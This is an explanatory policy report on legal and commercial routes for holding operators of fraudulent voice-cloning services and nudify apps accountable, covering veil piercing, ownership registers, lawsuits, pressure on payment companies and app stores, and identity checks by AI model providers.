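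American courts pierce the corporate veil more often than the doctrine's reputation suggests. In a 1991 study of about 1,600 reported cases, the law professor Robert Thompson found that courts did so in roughly 40% of them. Tort victims succeeded less often (31%) than people who had a contract with the company (42%). This is odd because people can ask for a personal guarantee before signing a contract, while accident victims have no such chance. The figures cover only disputes that reached a written decision, so they are weak evidence about creditors who gave up earlier.

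Courts rarely pierce the corporate veil only because a company had little money, and a careful owner can avoid most of the other warning signs by keeping a separate bank account and proper records. Piercing is therefore most useful against dishonest operators who were also disorganised.

### Successor companies and transferred property

A company that buys another's assets does not normally take on the seller's debts. American courts recognise four main exceptions: the buyer agreed to take on the debts, the deal was in effect a merger, the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, or the parties made the sale to escape creditors. To find a mere continuation, courts typically look for the same owners and managers and for a sale at less than a fair price.

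Automators AI is an example of the pattern these exceptions address. According to McGraw Hill, the brothers sold a business called Empire and then started Automators AI at the beginning of 2023. The Fullerton Observer (2023) described Empire as one of Automators' earlier names. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* (2023) named the old company, the new one, three others and the people behind them as defendants, which avoided any argument about which company had inherited which debts.

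Private victims could do the same if they knew all the names. Successor liability is hardest to establish when the new company buys nothing from the old one. For example, the owners of a voice-cloning service could rebuild its website, customer list and account with a model provider in days. One Owl Telecom, by contrast, kept its predecessors' customers and internet addresses. Even a successful claim may produce only a judgment against another company with no assets.

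Creditors can also pursue property that a company has transferred to others. In most American states, a court can undo a transfer made to hinder or defraud creditors. It can also undo a transfer by an insolvent company that did not get reasonably equivalent value in return, regardless of intent. The usual time limit is four years. A recipient who paid a fair price in good faith can keep the property.

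The FTC can similarly pursue proceeds held by family members and friends. It can name a person who received the proceeds as a "relief defendant" without accusing that person of taking part, and a court can order the person to return any proceeds they have no legitimate claim to. In the FBA Machine case, the FTC added Rozenfeld's wife as a relief defendant.

### Bans on future business

The Ascend order permanently bars both founders from selling business opportunities or business coaching, whatever company they use. It also bars them from helping others sell these, whether by processing payments, writing sales scripts or serving as a director. This should make it harder for them to resume the business through a friend's company.

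For ten years, the founders must also tell the FTC within 14 days if they take on a new role in any business or change their names. They must report new companies they own or control that could affect their duties under the order. A breach can lead to contempt proceedings, in which the FTC doesn't have to prove the original fraud again.

However, the ban is narrow and would not stop either founder from opening a voice-cloning service, although the order's general prohibition on deceiving customers would still apply. Enforcement also depends largely on honest reports from people the FTC has accused of dishonesty. Lifetime telemarketing bans have failed to keep some repeat offenders out of the robocall business.

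Still, a ban can hurt an owner far more than a suspended judgment. The three owners of Air AI paid $50,000 between them, but none may sell a business opportunity again. That could be a large loss for someone who makes a living from such sales, whether or not they have savings.

### The American ownership register that lasted a year

All of these routes require the name of a person behind the company. Congress tried to make those names available to investigators through the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. Small companies had to give FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, the name, date of birth, address and identity document number of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who held at least 25% of the company or had substantial control of it. Investigators could search the database, which was closed to the public.

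Clayton (2026), in *Treasury narrows BOI rule to foreigners*, gives an estimate that the beneficial ownership information (BOI) reporting requirement covered 32 million small businesses, including 230,000 farms. Reporting began in January 2024, and lawsuits soon interrupted it. In March 2025, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) exempted American companies and American owners.

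A final rule made US firms' exemption from beneficial ownership reporting permanent in August 2026. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced the rule and said FinCEN would delete the information it had already collected about Americans. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the rule would spare millions of law-abiding owners without compromising national security. Critics warned that the rule could make illicit finance easier, according to Dunya News' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026).

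Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that the remaining rule covers certain companies formed under foreign law that register to do business in an American state. Describing the rule as a check on foreigners is a little misleading, because a foreigner who forms a new company in Delaware does not have to report. Anyone who wants to hide can choose the exempt kind of company.

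New York's own ownership disclosure law took effect in January 2026, but Troutman Pepper Locke notes that it too applies only to foreign companies. Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* says the federal exemption is "not necessarily" the end of the Act for domestic companies. The statute is still law, so a later administration could write a broader rule, though it would have to collect the deleted records again.

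The register operated too briefly to show how many hidden owners it would have exposed. In the Ascend case, the FTC traced money through bank records and made the founders disclose their assets under oath. A register might have led investigators to companies like Sir Buster sooner, but only if the founders had reported their ownership truthfully. Without a register, a supplier such as a bank or an AI company that wants to know who owns a customer has to ask the customer and check the answer itself.

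### Identity checks in the United Kingdom

Britain, by contrast, has since 2016 required companies to name the people who control them, usually those with more than 25% of the shares or votes, in a register that anyone can search for free. For years, however, the registrar, Companies House, accepted most filings without checking them, so people could register false names or use a stranger's address.

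The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave Companies House the power to question and reject filings, and introduced identity checks. Since November 18, 2025, new directors have had to verify their identities before they take office, either through a government service that compares their face with a photo document or through an authorised agent such as an accountant. The transition period for existing directors and controllers was about a year, due to end in November 2026. Companies House expected six to seven million people to verify their identities.

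Each verified person receives a personal code to use for every company role. This should help investigators connect a dissolved company with its successor, even when the two have different names and addresses. The checks confirm a director's identity, but not whether that person makes the company's decisions. It is too early to tell whether the checks have reduced fraud, since many existing directors had until this autumn to comply.

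### When directors dissolve the company first

British regulators have long been able to disqualify the directors of insolvent companies for between two and fifteen years. Before December 2021, a director could often avoid an investigation by having the company struck off the register without insolvency proceedings, because the Insolvency Service would first have had to get a court to restore the company. A 2021 Act let the Service investigate and disqualify former directors of dissolved companies directly. A court can also order a disqualified director to compensate creditors who lost money through the misconduct.

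The government introduced the change partly because it feared owners would dissolve companies to avoid repaying pandemic loans. In the year to March 2024, the Insolvency Service obtained about 1,200 disqualifications, roughly two-thirds of them for abuse of pandemic support. That total also includes directors of companies that went through ordinary insolvency, so it overstates what the 2021 Act achieved. Anyone who runs a company while disqualified commits a crime and becomes personally liable for the debts it takes on during that time.

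A separate British rule on nuisance calls is closer to the problem of AI callers. In 2018 the government reported that the privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had collected only £9.7 million of the £17.8 million in fines it had imposed since 2010. Some companies had gone into liquidation to avoid paying. That 54% recovery rate is still far better than the FCC's record on robocall fines.

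Since December 2018, the Information Commissioner has been able to fine directors personally, up to £500,000 under the original rules. The Commissioner must show that the company's breach happened with the director's consent or connivance, or because of the director's neglect. Neglect covers a director who took no interest in what the company was doing. American authorities usually have to prove more than neglect to make an individual pay. But few public reports describe such fines, so their deterrent effect is mostly conjecture. A director who has moved abroad can also ignore a fine as easily as Kramer ignored his.

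### Australia's rules against phoenix companies

In Australia, "illegal phoenixing" means moving a company's business to a new company so that the old company's creditors get nothing. A 2018 report by the accounting firm PwC for the Australian authorities estimated its direct cost at A$2.85 billion to A$5.13 billion a year.

Australia responded with two main reforms. One, in force since 2021, requires directors to prove their identity once and obtain a permanent 15-digit number, which they keep when they change companies. This prevents people from registering invented directors and should help officials trace someone through a series of failed companies. The government had planned to connect the numbers to a new national company register, but abandoned that project in August 2023 after a review found it could cost up to A$2.8 billion. That made the numbers less useful to creditors, who had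 hoped to look up a director's history themselves.

The second reform, in force since February 2020, prohibits "creditor-defeating dispositions". A company makes one if it transfers property for less than both the property's market value and the best price reasonably obtainable, and the transfer keeps the property from creditors or seriously delays their access to it. A liquidator can recover the property if the company was insolvent at the time, became insolvent because of the transfer, or collapsed within the following year. Directors who knowingly or recklessly allow such a transfer can go to prison for up to ten years.

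In an early test in 2022, the Supreme Court of Victoria set aside the sale of Intellicomms' assets. The company, which provided access to translation services, had sold them for just over A$20,000 on the day it went into liquidation. The buyer was a new company whose only director was the sister of Intellicomms' director.

The same law also bars directors from backdating a resignation by months to avoid responsibility for a collapse, and generally prevents the last remaining director from resigning and leaving a company with nobody in charge. These measures work best when a company owned something worth transferring. A small AI deployer may have only its software settings and customer contacts, and a liquidator would find it hard to prove what those were worth.

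### Nominees and foreign owners

A nominee director lends their name to a company that someone else controls. The law usually responds by giving nominees the same duties and liabilities as any other director. This might discourage an accountant with a house and a professional licence, but it will do much less to discourage a student or a person in debt who signs for a few hundred dollars, because that nominee is judgment-proof too.

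Firms that set up companies could catch some nominees by asking who will be in control. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed about 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries, sending more than 7,400 emails in all, to test how well they ask. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none at all. American firms did worse than those in many well-known tax havens. The experiment is more than a decade old, and some countries have since tightened their rules, but it suggests that a register's reliability will depend on how well people check the entries.

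Making it an offence to act as an undisclosed front may help more than requiring another form. Prosecutors could then offer a nominee leniency for identifying the real owner. They would first need a reason to suspect the company, which may be most likely to come from a bank or payment firm that notices one person controlling the accounts of eight companies.

Foreign ownership is harder to overcome, because even an accurate register entry does little against owners abroad whom a victim cannot reach in court, such as the alleged owners of the nudify app ClothOff. Governments can seize property in the country and block domestic suppliers, so the register is most useful when such an owner keeps money there or needs a local bank account.

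### Privacy and honest founders

Ownership registers also expose people who have done nothing wrong. A public register could help a former partner or a stalker find a founder's home address, or help criminals choose wealthy targets. In November 2022, the European Union's Court of Justice struck down a requirement to open ownership registers to the general public because it interfered too much with privacy.

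The privacy objection is much stronger against a public register than against one that only investigators can search. The American database was closed to the public, so privacy alone seems a weak reason for abolishing it, although any database can leak. The burden on small businesses was a better reason. At only an hour per form, 32 million businesses would have spent 32 million hours, mostly recording the owners of farms and shops that no investigator would look up. A rule limited to companies offering a risky service, such as cloned voices for calling campaigns, would be far less burdensome, but it would be easier to evade because a company could misdescribe what it does.

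Honest founders have a similar complaint about personal liability. Someone who builds a small AI product may be unable to foresee every misuse, and might not start the company if they could lose their home because of one customer's fraud. Limited liability can encourage people to take useful risks, even in a one-person business. LoPucki's proposal to make controllers liable for all of a company's torts would remove this protection from careful owners as well as careless ones.

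The British standard for nuisance calls seems a better compromise. It makes owners liable only if they agreed to the violation or neglected their duties. It would also give the owner of a voice-cloning service a practical reason to check customers and keep records of the checks. However, a regulator must investigate how each owner behaved, which takes longer than holding whoever was in charge automatically liable and gives a dishonest owner more time to spend the money. Wider use of early asset freezes would reduce that risk, but courts would need to lift them quickly when the evidence is weak, because a freeze that lasts for months can ruin an honest company before it can defend itself.

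## Nudify apps: foreign operators and the services they depend on

An asset freeze works only where a court has power over the owner or the bank. The people who run nudify apps are often beyond that power, so authorities have focused more on the businesses that serve them. Users of a nudify app upload a photo of a clothed person, and an image model turns it into a realistic fake nude of the same person. Most of these services give away a few images and then sell credits for more.

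Users often aim these tools at classmates. In a recent survey for UNICEF, 1.2 million children across 11 countries said they had been targets of a fake nude (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*).

### San Francisco's suit

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of the most visited nudify websites. His *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* alleges that such sites grew out of open-source image models, which anyone can download and train further on pornographic pictures. Some developers later added safeguards to new releases, but the earlier releases still circulate and nobody can recall them.

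Having a city bring the case probably helped. A victim suing a tool's maker has to show which tool made the picture, and Chiu's deputy, Yvonne Meré, explained in the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024) that the images carry no marks linking them to a website. Chiu sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices and lets a city attorney act for the public. His office could therefore rely on how the sites worked and advertised themselves, without tracing any particular image. It argued that the operators had broken laws on nonconsensual sexual images or helped their users break them.

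The first complaint named five companies and one person, and listed five other operators as unknown. By March 2025 the city had identified more of them, and the San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) named ten defendants and 22 websites. When Chiu updated Mantzarlis in February 2026, eight defendants had been formally served with the court papers.

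| Defendant | Location in the complaint | Sites | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briver LLC | New Mexico | 2 | Settled |
| Richard Tang | Illinois | 1 | Settled |
| Itai Tech | England | 5 | Default judgment expected |
| Defirex | Estonia | 1 | Default judgment expected |
| CodeBionic Labs | Estonia | 1 | Default judgment expected |
| Gaofan Xu | China | 2 | Not yet served |
| Sol Ecom | Florida company with a Los Angeles address | 7 | No outcome reported |
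| Augustin Gribinets | Estonia | 1 | No outcome reported |
| Artem and Bakhadyr Ashirbekov | Spain | 2 | No outcome reported |

Both of the defendants who settled were in the United States. There appears to be no public report that the court has since entered the three default judgments. Even if it does, they may not be worth much, because San Francisco is asking for civil penalties, and courts in England, for example, traditionally refuse to enforce penalties that a foreign government has won.

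The Briver settlement shows how little even a successful case may cost an operator. The company agreed to pay $100,000, and a permanent injunction bars it and its owners from running any website that creates nonconsensual deepfake pornography, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so $100,000 is the maximum for 40 violations. Briver's two sites were among the smaller targets. They had about 5.5 million visits in the first half of 2024, roughly 2.5% of the 220 million that the complaint attributes to all 16 sites.

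The suit has had more effect on the websites than on their owners. Ten sites were offline or inaccessible in California by June 2025, and 11 by February 2026. Some domain registrars, which sell web addresses, and registries, which keep the master lists of addresses, had agreed to help. Making a site inaccessible in California is a weaker result than shutting it down, because the site can still operate elsewhere and Californians can get around the block with software that disguises their location.

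### ClothOff, and the problem of serving papers

ClothOff had more than three million users in November 2024 and is known as the largest of these services, according to New Jersey 101.5, a radio station. Mealey's *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into 'Hyperrealistic' Porn* (October 2025) reported that a minor and her parents had sued ClothOff in federal court in New Jersey. The girl, who was 17 when she sued, says a classmate used ClothOff in 2023 to turn an Instagram photo of her at the beach into a fake nude. She wants the court to take the site offline and have all its content deleted.

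She had already sued the classmate, partly to find out what had happened. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, that people in such cases invoke their right not to incriminate themselves because the claims involve child pornography laws. He said this makes it very hard to get information from anybody. So even a victim who knows who made the image may struggle to prove which service produced it.

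The new suit names AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, and two siblings in Minsk, Belarus, who allegedly developed and run the app. But San Francisco's complaint attributes ClothOff to Sol Ecom, the Florida company. Both accounts could be partly true. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) described ClothOff as part of a loose network that included DrawNudes, a site San Francisco also attributes to Sol Ecom. Still, when two lawsuits name different owners for the same website, a victim with less legal help has little chance of identifying the right one.

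ClothOff says that its service cannot be used to make sexual images of children and that it blocks attempts to make images of people without their consent. The defendants have not had to defend those statements in court. TechCrunch reported in January 2026 that the student's lawyers, who include a Yale Law School clinic, were still trying to serve the defendants. There appears to be no public report of a ruling on the student's claims.

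A plaintiff may be able to serve the papers. Companies in the British Virgin Islands must have a registered agent there, who can receive documents. American courts have also let plaintiffs serve foreign website operators electronically. In *Louis Vuitton Malletier v. lvhut.net et al* (2022), the federal court for the Southern District of Florida let Louis Vuitton serve alleged counterfeiters by email and through a website, using the addresses they had given when they registered their domains. A court might accept something similar for ClothOff. But this would only make a default judgment possible, and a court in Minsk is unlikely to enforce it.

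The suit also names the messaging service Telegram, which hosted bots (automated accounts) that gave people access to ClothOff, according to India Weekly's *Teen sues 'ClothOff' developer over fake nude images*. Telegram is only a nominal defendant, meaning the student wants a court order to bind it but does not seek damages from it. If she wins, an order binding Telegram could do more to limit access to ClothOff than one addressed to the siblings.

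According to the complaint, several other nudify sites get their images through ClothOff's API, which lets other programs use its service. If so, shutting down ClothOff would also disable some of its apparent competitors, at least until they found another supplier.

### Seizing web addresses

Prosecutors can sometimes take over a site's address before they find its owner. With a warrant, they can make a registry within the court's jurisdiction redirect the address to a government notice. In June 2026 the US Departments of Justice and Homeland Security seized two domains that carried thousands of fake sexual images of famous women. In September the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized 12 websites with images of about 1,200 people, which his office believes is the largest seizure of its kind (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*). Bragg said his office could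 act against any such site that people could open from Manhattan.

These sites published images, whereas San Francisco sued the operators of tools that make them. Anyone who visits a publishing site can see the evidence, and most of the criminal laws address publication. New York has criminalized the distribution of sexually explicit deepfakes since 2023, and the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 covers publishing them. These laws apply less easily to a tool that gives an image only to the customer who ordered it, though the customer may well commit a crime by sharing it.

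The owner of either kind of site can put it back up at a new address if they still have the files. San Francisco lists ClothOff under four different domain endings. There appears to be no public report on whether the sites seized in 2026 have come back online.

An earlier move suggests that operators lose customers when they change web addresses. In May 2024, one of the operators San Francisco later sued moved its undressing feature to a new website and assured users that the functions and prices were the same. The new site had 166,000 views in about three months. The old one, which also offered other AI pornography, had 22.5 million visits in six months. But this operator moved voluntarily and could still direct people from the old site to the new one, which an operator can't do after a seizure.

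Losing an important supplier can be worse for a site than losing its web address. MrDeepfakes, a large site for publishing deepfakes, closed in May 2025 after journalists investigated it. A notice on the site said that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn, that data had been lost and that the site would not relaunch. The notice did not name the provider, and the owners may have had other reasons to stop, such as the journalists' investigation.

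### Hosts, sign-in buttons and advertising

The nudify trade depends heavily on ordinary technology companies. In a study of 85 nudify sites, Indicator found that Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery (keeping copies of a site's pages on servers near its visitors) for 62 of them, and that 53 let users sign in with a Google account. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) also found that the trade's technical infrastructure is concentrated, and that users reach the tools through search engines and social media.

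Concentration makes these companies easy to find and pressure, but the sites would not necessarily close without them. The sites could move to many other hosts, some in countries where complaints achieve little, and could replace a sign-in button even more easily. At least 14 of the 16 sites in San Francisco's first complaint accepted Google accounts, but another relied on email addresses and still had almost 13.5 million visits in six months.

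Sign-in companies may be more useful as a source of evidence. An investigator who obtained Google's records could see which account signed in to a nudify site on the day someone made an image. That might help trace images, though it would identify the customer before the site's owner. Obtaining the records would require a legal process with proper limits, because they could also expose people who visited a site but harmed nobody.

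A company that bans an app from its platform may still be connected to it in other ways. Google, Discord and X are among the companies that have banned ClothOff, according to New Jersey 101.5, but San Francisco's March 2025 complaint listed all three as sign-in options for the app.

Advertising is another possible pressure point, because a new site relies on others to send it visitors. In June 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued a Hong Kong company, Joy Timeline, to stop it advertising nudify apps called CrushAI. Mantzarlis had found more than 8,000 of these ads on Meta's platforms in the first two weeks of that year, and estimated that about 90% of the traffic to CrushAI's sites came from Facebook and Instagram. A service that depends so much on one company can be cut off by it, much as a phone company can be cut off by carriers that refuse to deal with it. But Meta had to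 catch the ads first, and the advertiser kept creating new accounts and domain names.

Some operators plan for such losses. Jarvis, in *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, found that backup websites, referral networks and several payment routes can keep a business going after Telegram removes one of its bots. Removing a bot also does not affect the companies that generate its images.

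### What spam researchers learned by buying things

Research on spam gives the best evidence on which supplier to target, though only by analogy. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues examined how spammers made money from drugs, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. They followed nearly a billion web links from spam over three months and recorded the registrars, name servers and web hosts behind them. They also placed 120 orders to find out which banks received customers' card payments.

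Spammers used many registrars and hosts, and could replace one quickly and cheaply. But just three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Setting up a new merchant account also took days or weeks, because it involved the bank, the payment processor and the card network. The researchers concluded that payment was the most vulnerable part of the business.

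*Priceless* (2012), a follow-up by Damon McCoy and colleagues, studied what happened when brand owners acted on this idea. The owners, or investigators working for them, bought counterfeit goods, noted which bank processed the payment and complained to the card network. The network could penalize the bank, which gave the bank a reason to close the seller's account. Over two years, the researchers saw sellers lose accounts and struggle to replace them. Some stopped taking cards or closed, and one complained on a forum that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Other sellers adapted by screening out buyers who looked like investigators. The pressure worked best when brand owners kept complaining.

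An investigator could do the same with a nudify site by buying credits, without uploading anyone's photo. The purchase might also reveal disguised payments. In 2024 Bellingcat found that ClothOff had sold its credits as downloadable gaming content through G2A, an online marketplace. G2A suspended the sellers and said it would report them to the authorities.

Payment records can also help find the operators. In *Amazon.com Inc. v. Parkhomenko* (W.D. Wash. 2024), Amazon obtained records from Payoneer, a payment company, about the accounts of sellers it had sued. Most of the IP addresses the sellers had used to access those accounts traced back to Ukraine and Belarus. A bank account often comes with better identity information than a domain name, although a front person can open one too.

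Results will probably be weaker against nudify sites than against spam, partly because the victims have less money. Drug and software companies were losing sales and could pay people to make test purchases every week. A teenager with a fake nude in circulation cannot, so a public prosecutor or a charity would have to do this work.

The other reason is cryptocurrency, which was hardly used for payments in 2011. According to San Francisco's first complaint, three of the unnamed operators accepted only cryptocurrency. Their sites had about 65 million visits in the first half of 2024, or 30% of the total, and included the most visited site on the list. Visits don't measure sales, and a free trial probably accounts for many of them. Still, given these figures, losing card payments alone seems unlikely to put every nudify site out of business.

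Most customers still have to buy cryptocurrency, and many will want to use a card. Indicator found that some sites used Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram to accept card payments, either directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech. Regulators could therefore pressure the companies that convert card payments into cryptocurrency. Even if this only made payment slower and more awkward, it might deter bored schoolboys, though not determined extortionists.

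### App stores

An app store has more control over a nudify service than a web host or a sign-in provider does. It reviews each app before listing it, holds the developer's account and often handles the payments. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported finding 55 nudify apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Both companies removed some of the apps.

In July Chiu sent Apple and Google legal demands over 13 apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps* reported that the apps mostly advertised themselves as face-swapping tools. This may help explain how they got through review. Chiu gave the companies 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with their developers. The letters focus on payment systems,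 not content moderation, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026).

That focus may have a legal purpose. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects online services from liability for what other people publish through them. In 2022, in a case about casino-style games, a federal judge in California held that Section 230 protected app stores from liability for offering the games but not for processing payments in them. An app store that takes a share of each sale would also struggle to argue that it is uninvolved.

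A California law, AB 621, has also strengthened the city's legal position. Since January 2026, a business can be liable under it for providing a service that keeps a deepfake pornography service running. The law presumes a violation if the business receives evidence of what its customer does and doesn't stop serving that customer within 30 days. This seems a reasonable compromise, because it doesn't require a host or payment company to inspect every customer in advance. It also applies to solvent companies that a California court can reach. There appears to be no public report that San Francisco has sued Apple or Google since its deadline passed in August.

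### When pressure on suppliers goes wrong

Cutting off a supplier's service can affect people who have done nothing wrong. In February 2011, US authorities investigating child abuse images seized a domain that many unrelated websites shared, and about 84,000 sites temporarily displayed a notice linking them to child pornography. A warrant for a single domain can cause this much harm if nobody checks what else depends on it. Removing one app from a store or closing one merchant account is much more precise.

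A mistaken seizure can also be hard to undo. The US government seized the domain of Dajaz1, a hip-hop blog, in November 2010 over alleged copyright infringement, and returned it about a year later without bringing a forfeiture case. That seizure at least involved a court process, whereas a payment company may close an account under its own terms without giving the customer an explanation or a right of appeal.

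Payment companies also have little reason to defend a customer who brings in small fees and bad publicity. In July 2025 the game store Itch.io hid all its adult games from search after payment processors pressured it, although many of the games were lawful. A processor that faces penalties for serving nudify sites might likewise drop artists, sex educators or makers of ordinary photo-editing software.

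Government pressure also raises a constitutional problem. In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled against an Illinois sheriff who had urged Visa and Mastercard to stop serving a website that carried adult advertisements. The sheriff had no authority over the card companies and used veiled threats to pressure them. The court held that this violated the First Amendment, even though he believed the ads promoted sex trafficking. San Francisco's letters seem easier to defend because they concern specific apps and the city can sue under a statute. A general request that payment companies avoid AI image services would be much riskier.

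Lawyers have also warned that the original suit could lead to wider First Amendment challenges, according to Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025). Operators who do not appear in court will not bring those challenges, so a default judgment would leave the city's legal theory largely untested.

These risks justify some safeguards, such as advance notice to the customer where no child is at immediate risk, a quick appeal, and public records of what a supplier has cut off at a government's request. But advance notice gives a dishonest operator time to set up a backup. For services whose advertising promises to undress anyone, a short suspension without notice, followed by a prompt review, might be better.

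### Minnesota's ban and xAI's challenge

Minnesota has gone further than California by banning the nudify function itself. Its governor signed the law on May 7, 2026, to take effect on August 1. People had used xAI's Grok chatbot to undress women and children in photos, and in late July the company asked a federal court to block the law.

The main objection is that the law covers far more than abuse. Mike Masnick argues on Techdirt that it borrows a definition of "intimate parts" that includes the inner thigh, and that it applies whether or not the person in the image objected. On the legal commentator Kathryn Tewson's reading, Grok would break the law if she asked it to replace the sundress in a photo of herself with a bikini and it did so. xAI added in its court filing that the law has no exemption for medical, artistic or political images, applies even if no one shares the image, and does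 not protect providers that police misuse.

Minnesota had a more careful model available. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), its Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing private sexual images, partly because the law required intent and lack of consent and exempted uses such as journalism. A nudify law with similar limits would still cover the sites in San Francisco's suit. It might be harder to enforce, because a state would have to prove that the person in each image had not consented, but an operator's advertisements offering nudes of "anyone" would help prosecutors make that case.

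Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI a temporary restraining order and then, by early September, a preliminary injunction. He relied heavily on the company's delay in suing and has not decided whether the law is constitutional. Masnick dislikes nudify apps and expects courts to strike down the law eventually, but he worries that people would take such a ruling as judicial approval of the apps.

Minnesota's law may also have less immediate effect on anonymous foreign operators than on companies like xAI, because those operators can ignore it until a host, payment company or app store cuts them off.

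## Identity checks by AI model providers and cloud companies

A model provider can cut off a deployer just as a web host or an app store can, and it usually knows more about what the deployer is doing. When a deployer pays for API access, the provider has the account, the payment record and, at least for a while, a log of what the deployer asked the model to do. A court starts with none of this information. The provider can also close the account within hours, even if it doesn't know the customer's real name.

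After the Biden calls, ElevenLabs suspended the account behind the recording within days, while the FCC took eight months to fine Steve Kramer and has not yet collected the fine. But ElevenLabs could have seen at most a script and a cloned voice, not the 9,581 calls. Providers also cannot question witnesses or freeze bank accounts, and they may not hold all the records, because a deployer that buys the model through a cloud company may deal only with that company.

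"Know your customer" can refer to several quite different things that a provider might do.

| Measure | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check at sign-up | Connects the account to a real person or registered company | The person may be a front for somebody else |
| Ownership check | Identifies who controls a corporate customer | The provider may have no reliable register to consult |
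| Monitoring of use | Reveals misuse by customers with genuine papers | It starts only after the customer has access |
| Suspension | Stops the service at once | The customer may open another account |
| Sharing bans | Warns other providers about a customer | A mistaken ban spreads too |

Suspension achieves little if the provider cannot recognise the same person the following week, and a sign-up check makes that easier.

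### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI introduced verification for organisations in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that customers had to provide a government-issued ID to use advanced models and some other features.

According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the process now has two parts, and a customer may have to complete either or both. For business verification, an organisation gives its legal name and address. OpenAI may also request a tax or registration number, official documents and a description of what the organisation does or plans to do with the service. It may check the answers against official records and screen the organisation for risk. For identity verification, an individual shows an original, physical ID and may have to take a selfie.

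Each individual can verify only one account or organisation. This makes it harder for a banned owner to return through a successor company, because they would need a second person with genuine identity documents as well as a new company name. It is not much harder if someone will lend their name for a few hundred dollars, as nominee directors do.

OpenAI's check controls access to particular products and models, not to the whole API. An organisation that fails it can keep using whatever it already had. That limits the damage when OpenAI wrongly rejects an honest customer, but it also lets a fraudster who fails the check carry on with an older model, which is good enough to write scam scripts.

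Anthropic began checking identity later. TechRadar reported in April 2026 that users of its Claude models would need a passport or driving licence to reach "certain capabilities". A new privacy policy covering these checks took effect on July 8. A company spokesperson said the checks applied to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave those users a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). But according to Anthropic's help page, the company may also ask for ID during routine checks of the platform.

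At that stage the policy covered the Free, Pro and Max consumer plans but not business, enterprise or API customers, according to Intelligence Briefing's June newsletter article *Your Anonymous AI Usage Is Coming To An End*. The policy therefore left out the customers most likely to be deployers. By August Anthropic had added business verification. An organisation provides its legal name, address and registration number, and the person acting for it shows a photo ID, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Anthropic still says both kinds of check are for "a few use cases" and does not specify which business or API customers they cover.

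Neither company's published list includes the names of a customer's owners, although OpenAI might look into them in its risk screening. Yet Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it does not serve. With no federal ownership register to consult, Anthropic would have to ask a new Delaware company who owns it and find a way to check the answer.

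Providers scrutinize access to their strongest systems most closely. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic released Fable 5 generally with safeguards, but removed some of those safeguards from Mythos 5 and gave only a limited group access to it. OpenAI also requires separate approval for some models, even for verified customers.

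Tiered access seems sensible, because a provider can investigate a few hundred customers much more carefully than a few million. It helps less against the deployers in the earlier cases, because none of them needed a model that could find flaws in software. Cloning a voice or faking a nude takes only a cheap, specialised tool.

### The order that shut out every customer

A rule about who may use a model is hard to apply if the provider does not know who its users are. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had apparently learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Just Security's *Legal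 Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government did not publish the order.

Intelligence Briefing blames the worldwide shutdown on a lack of identity records, though Anthropic's statement did not mention one. The explanation is plausible, but better records of the usual kind might not have helped, because neither a credit card nor an ordinary American driving licence shows its holder's citizenship.

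Identity checks were harder with business customers because Anthropic might know which company held an account, but only the company could know which of its staff had sent a request. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that the restriction could extend to foreign employees and contractors who used the models indirectly, for example through a coding tool that sent requests to Anthropic in the background.

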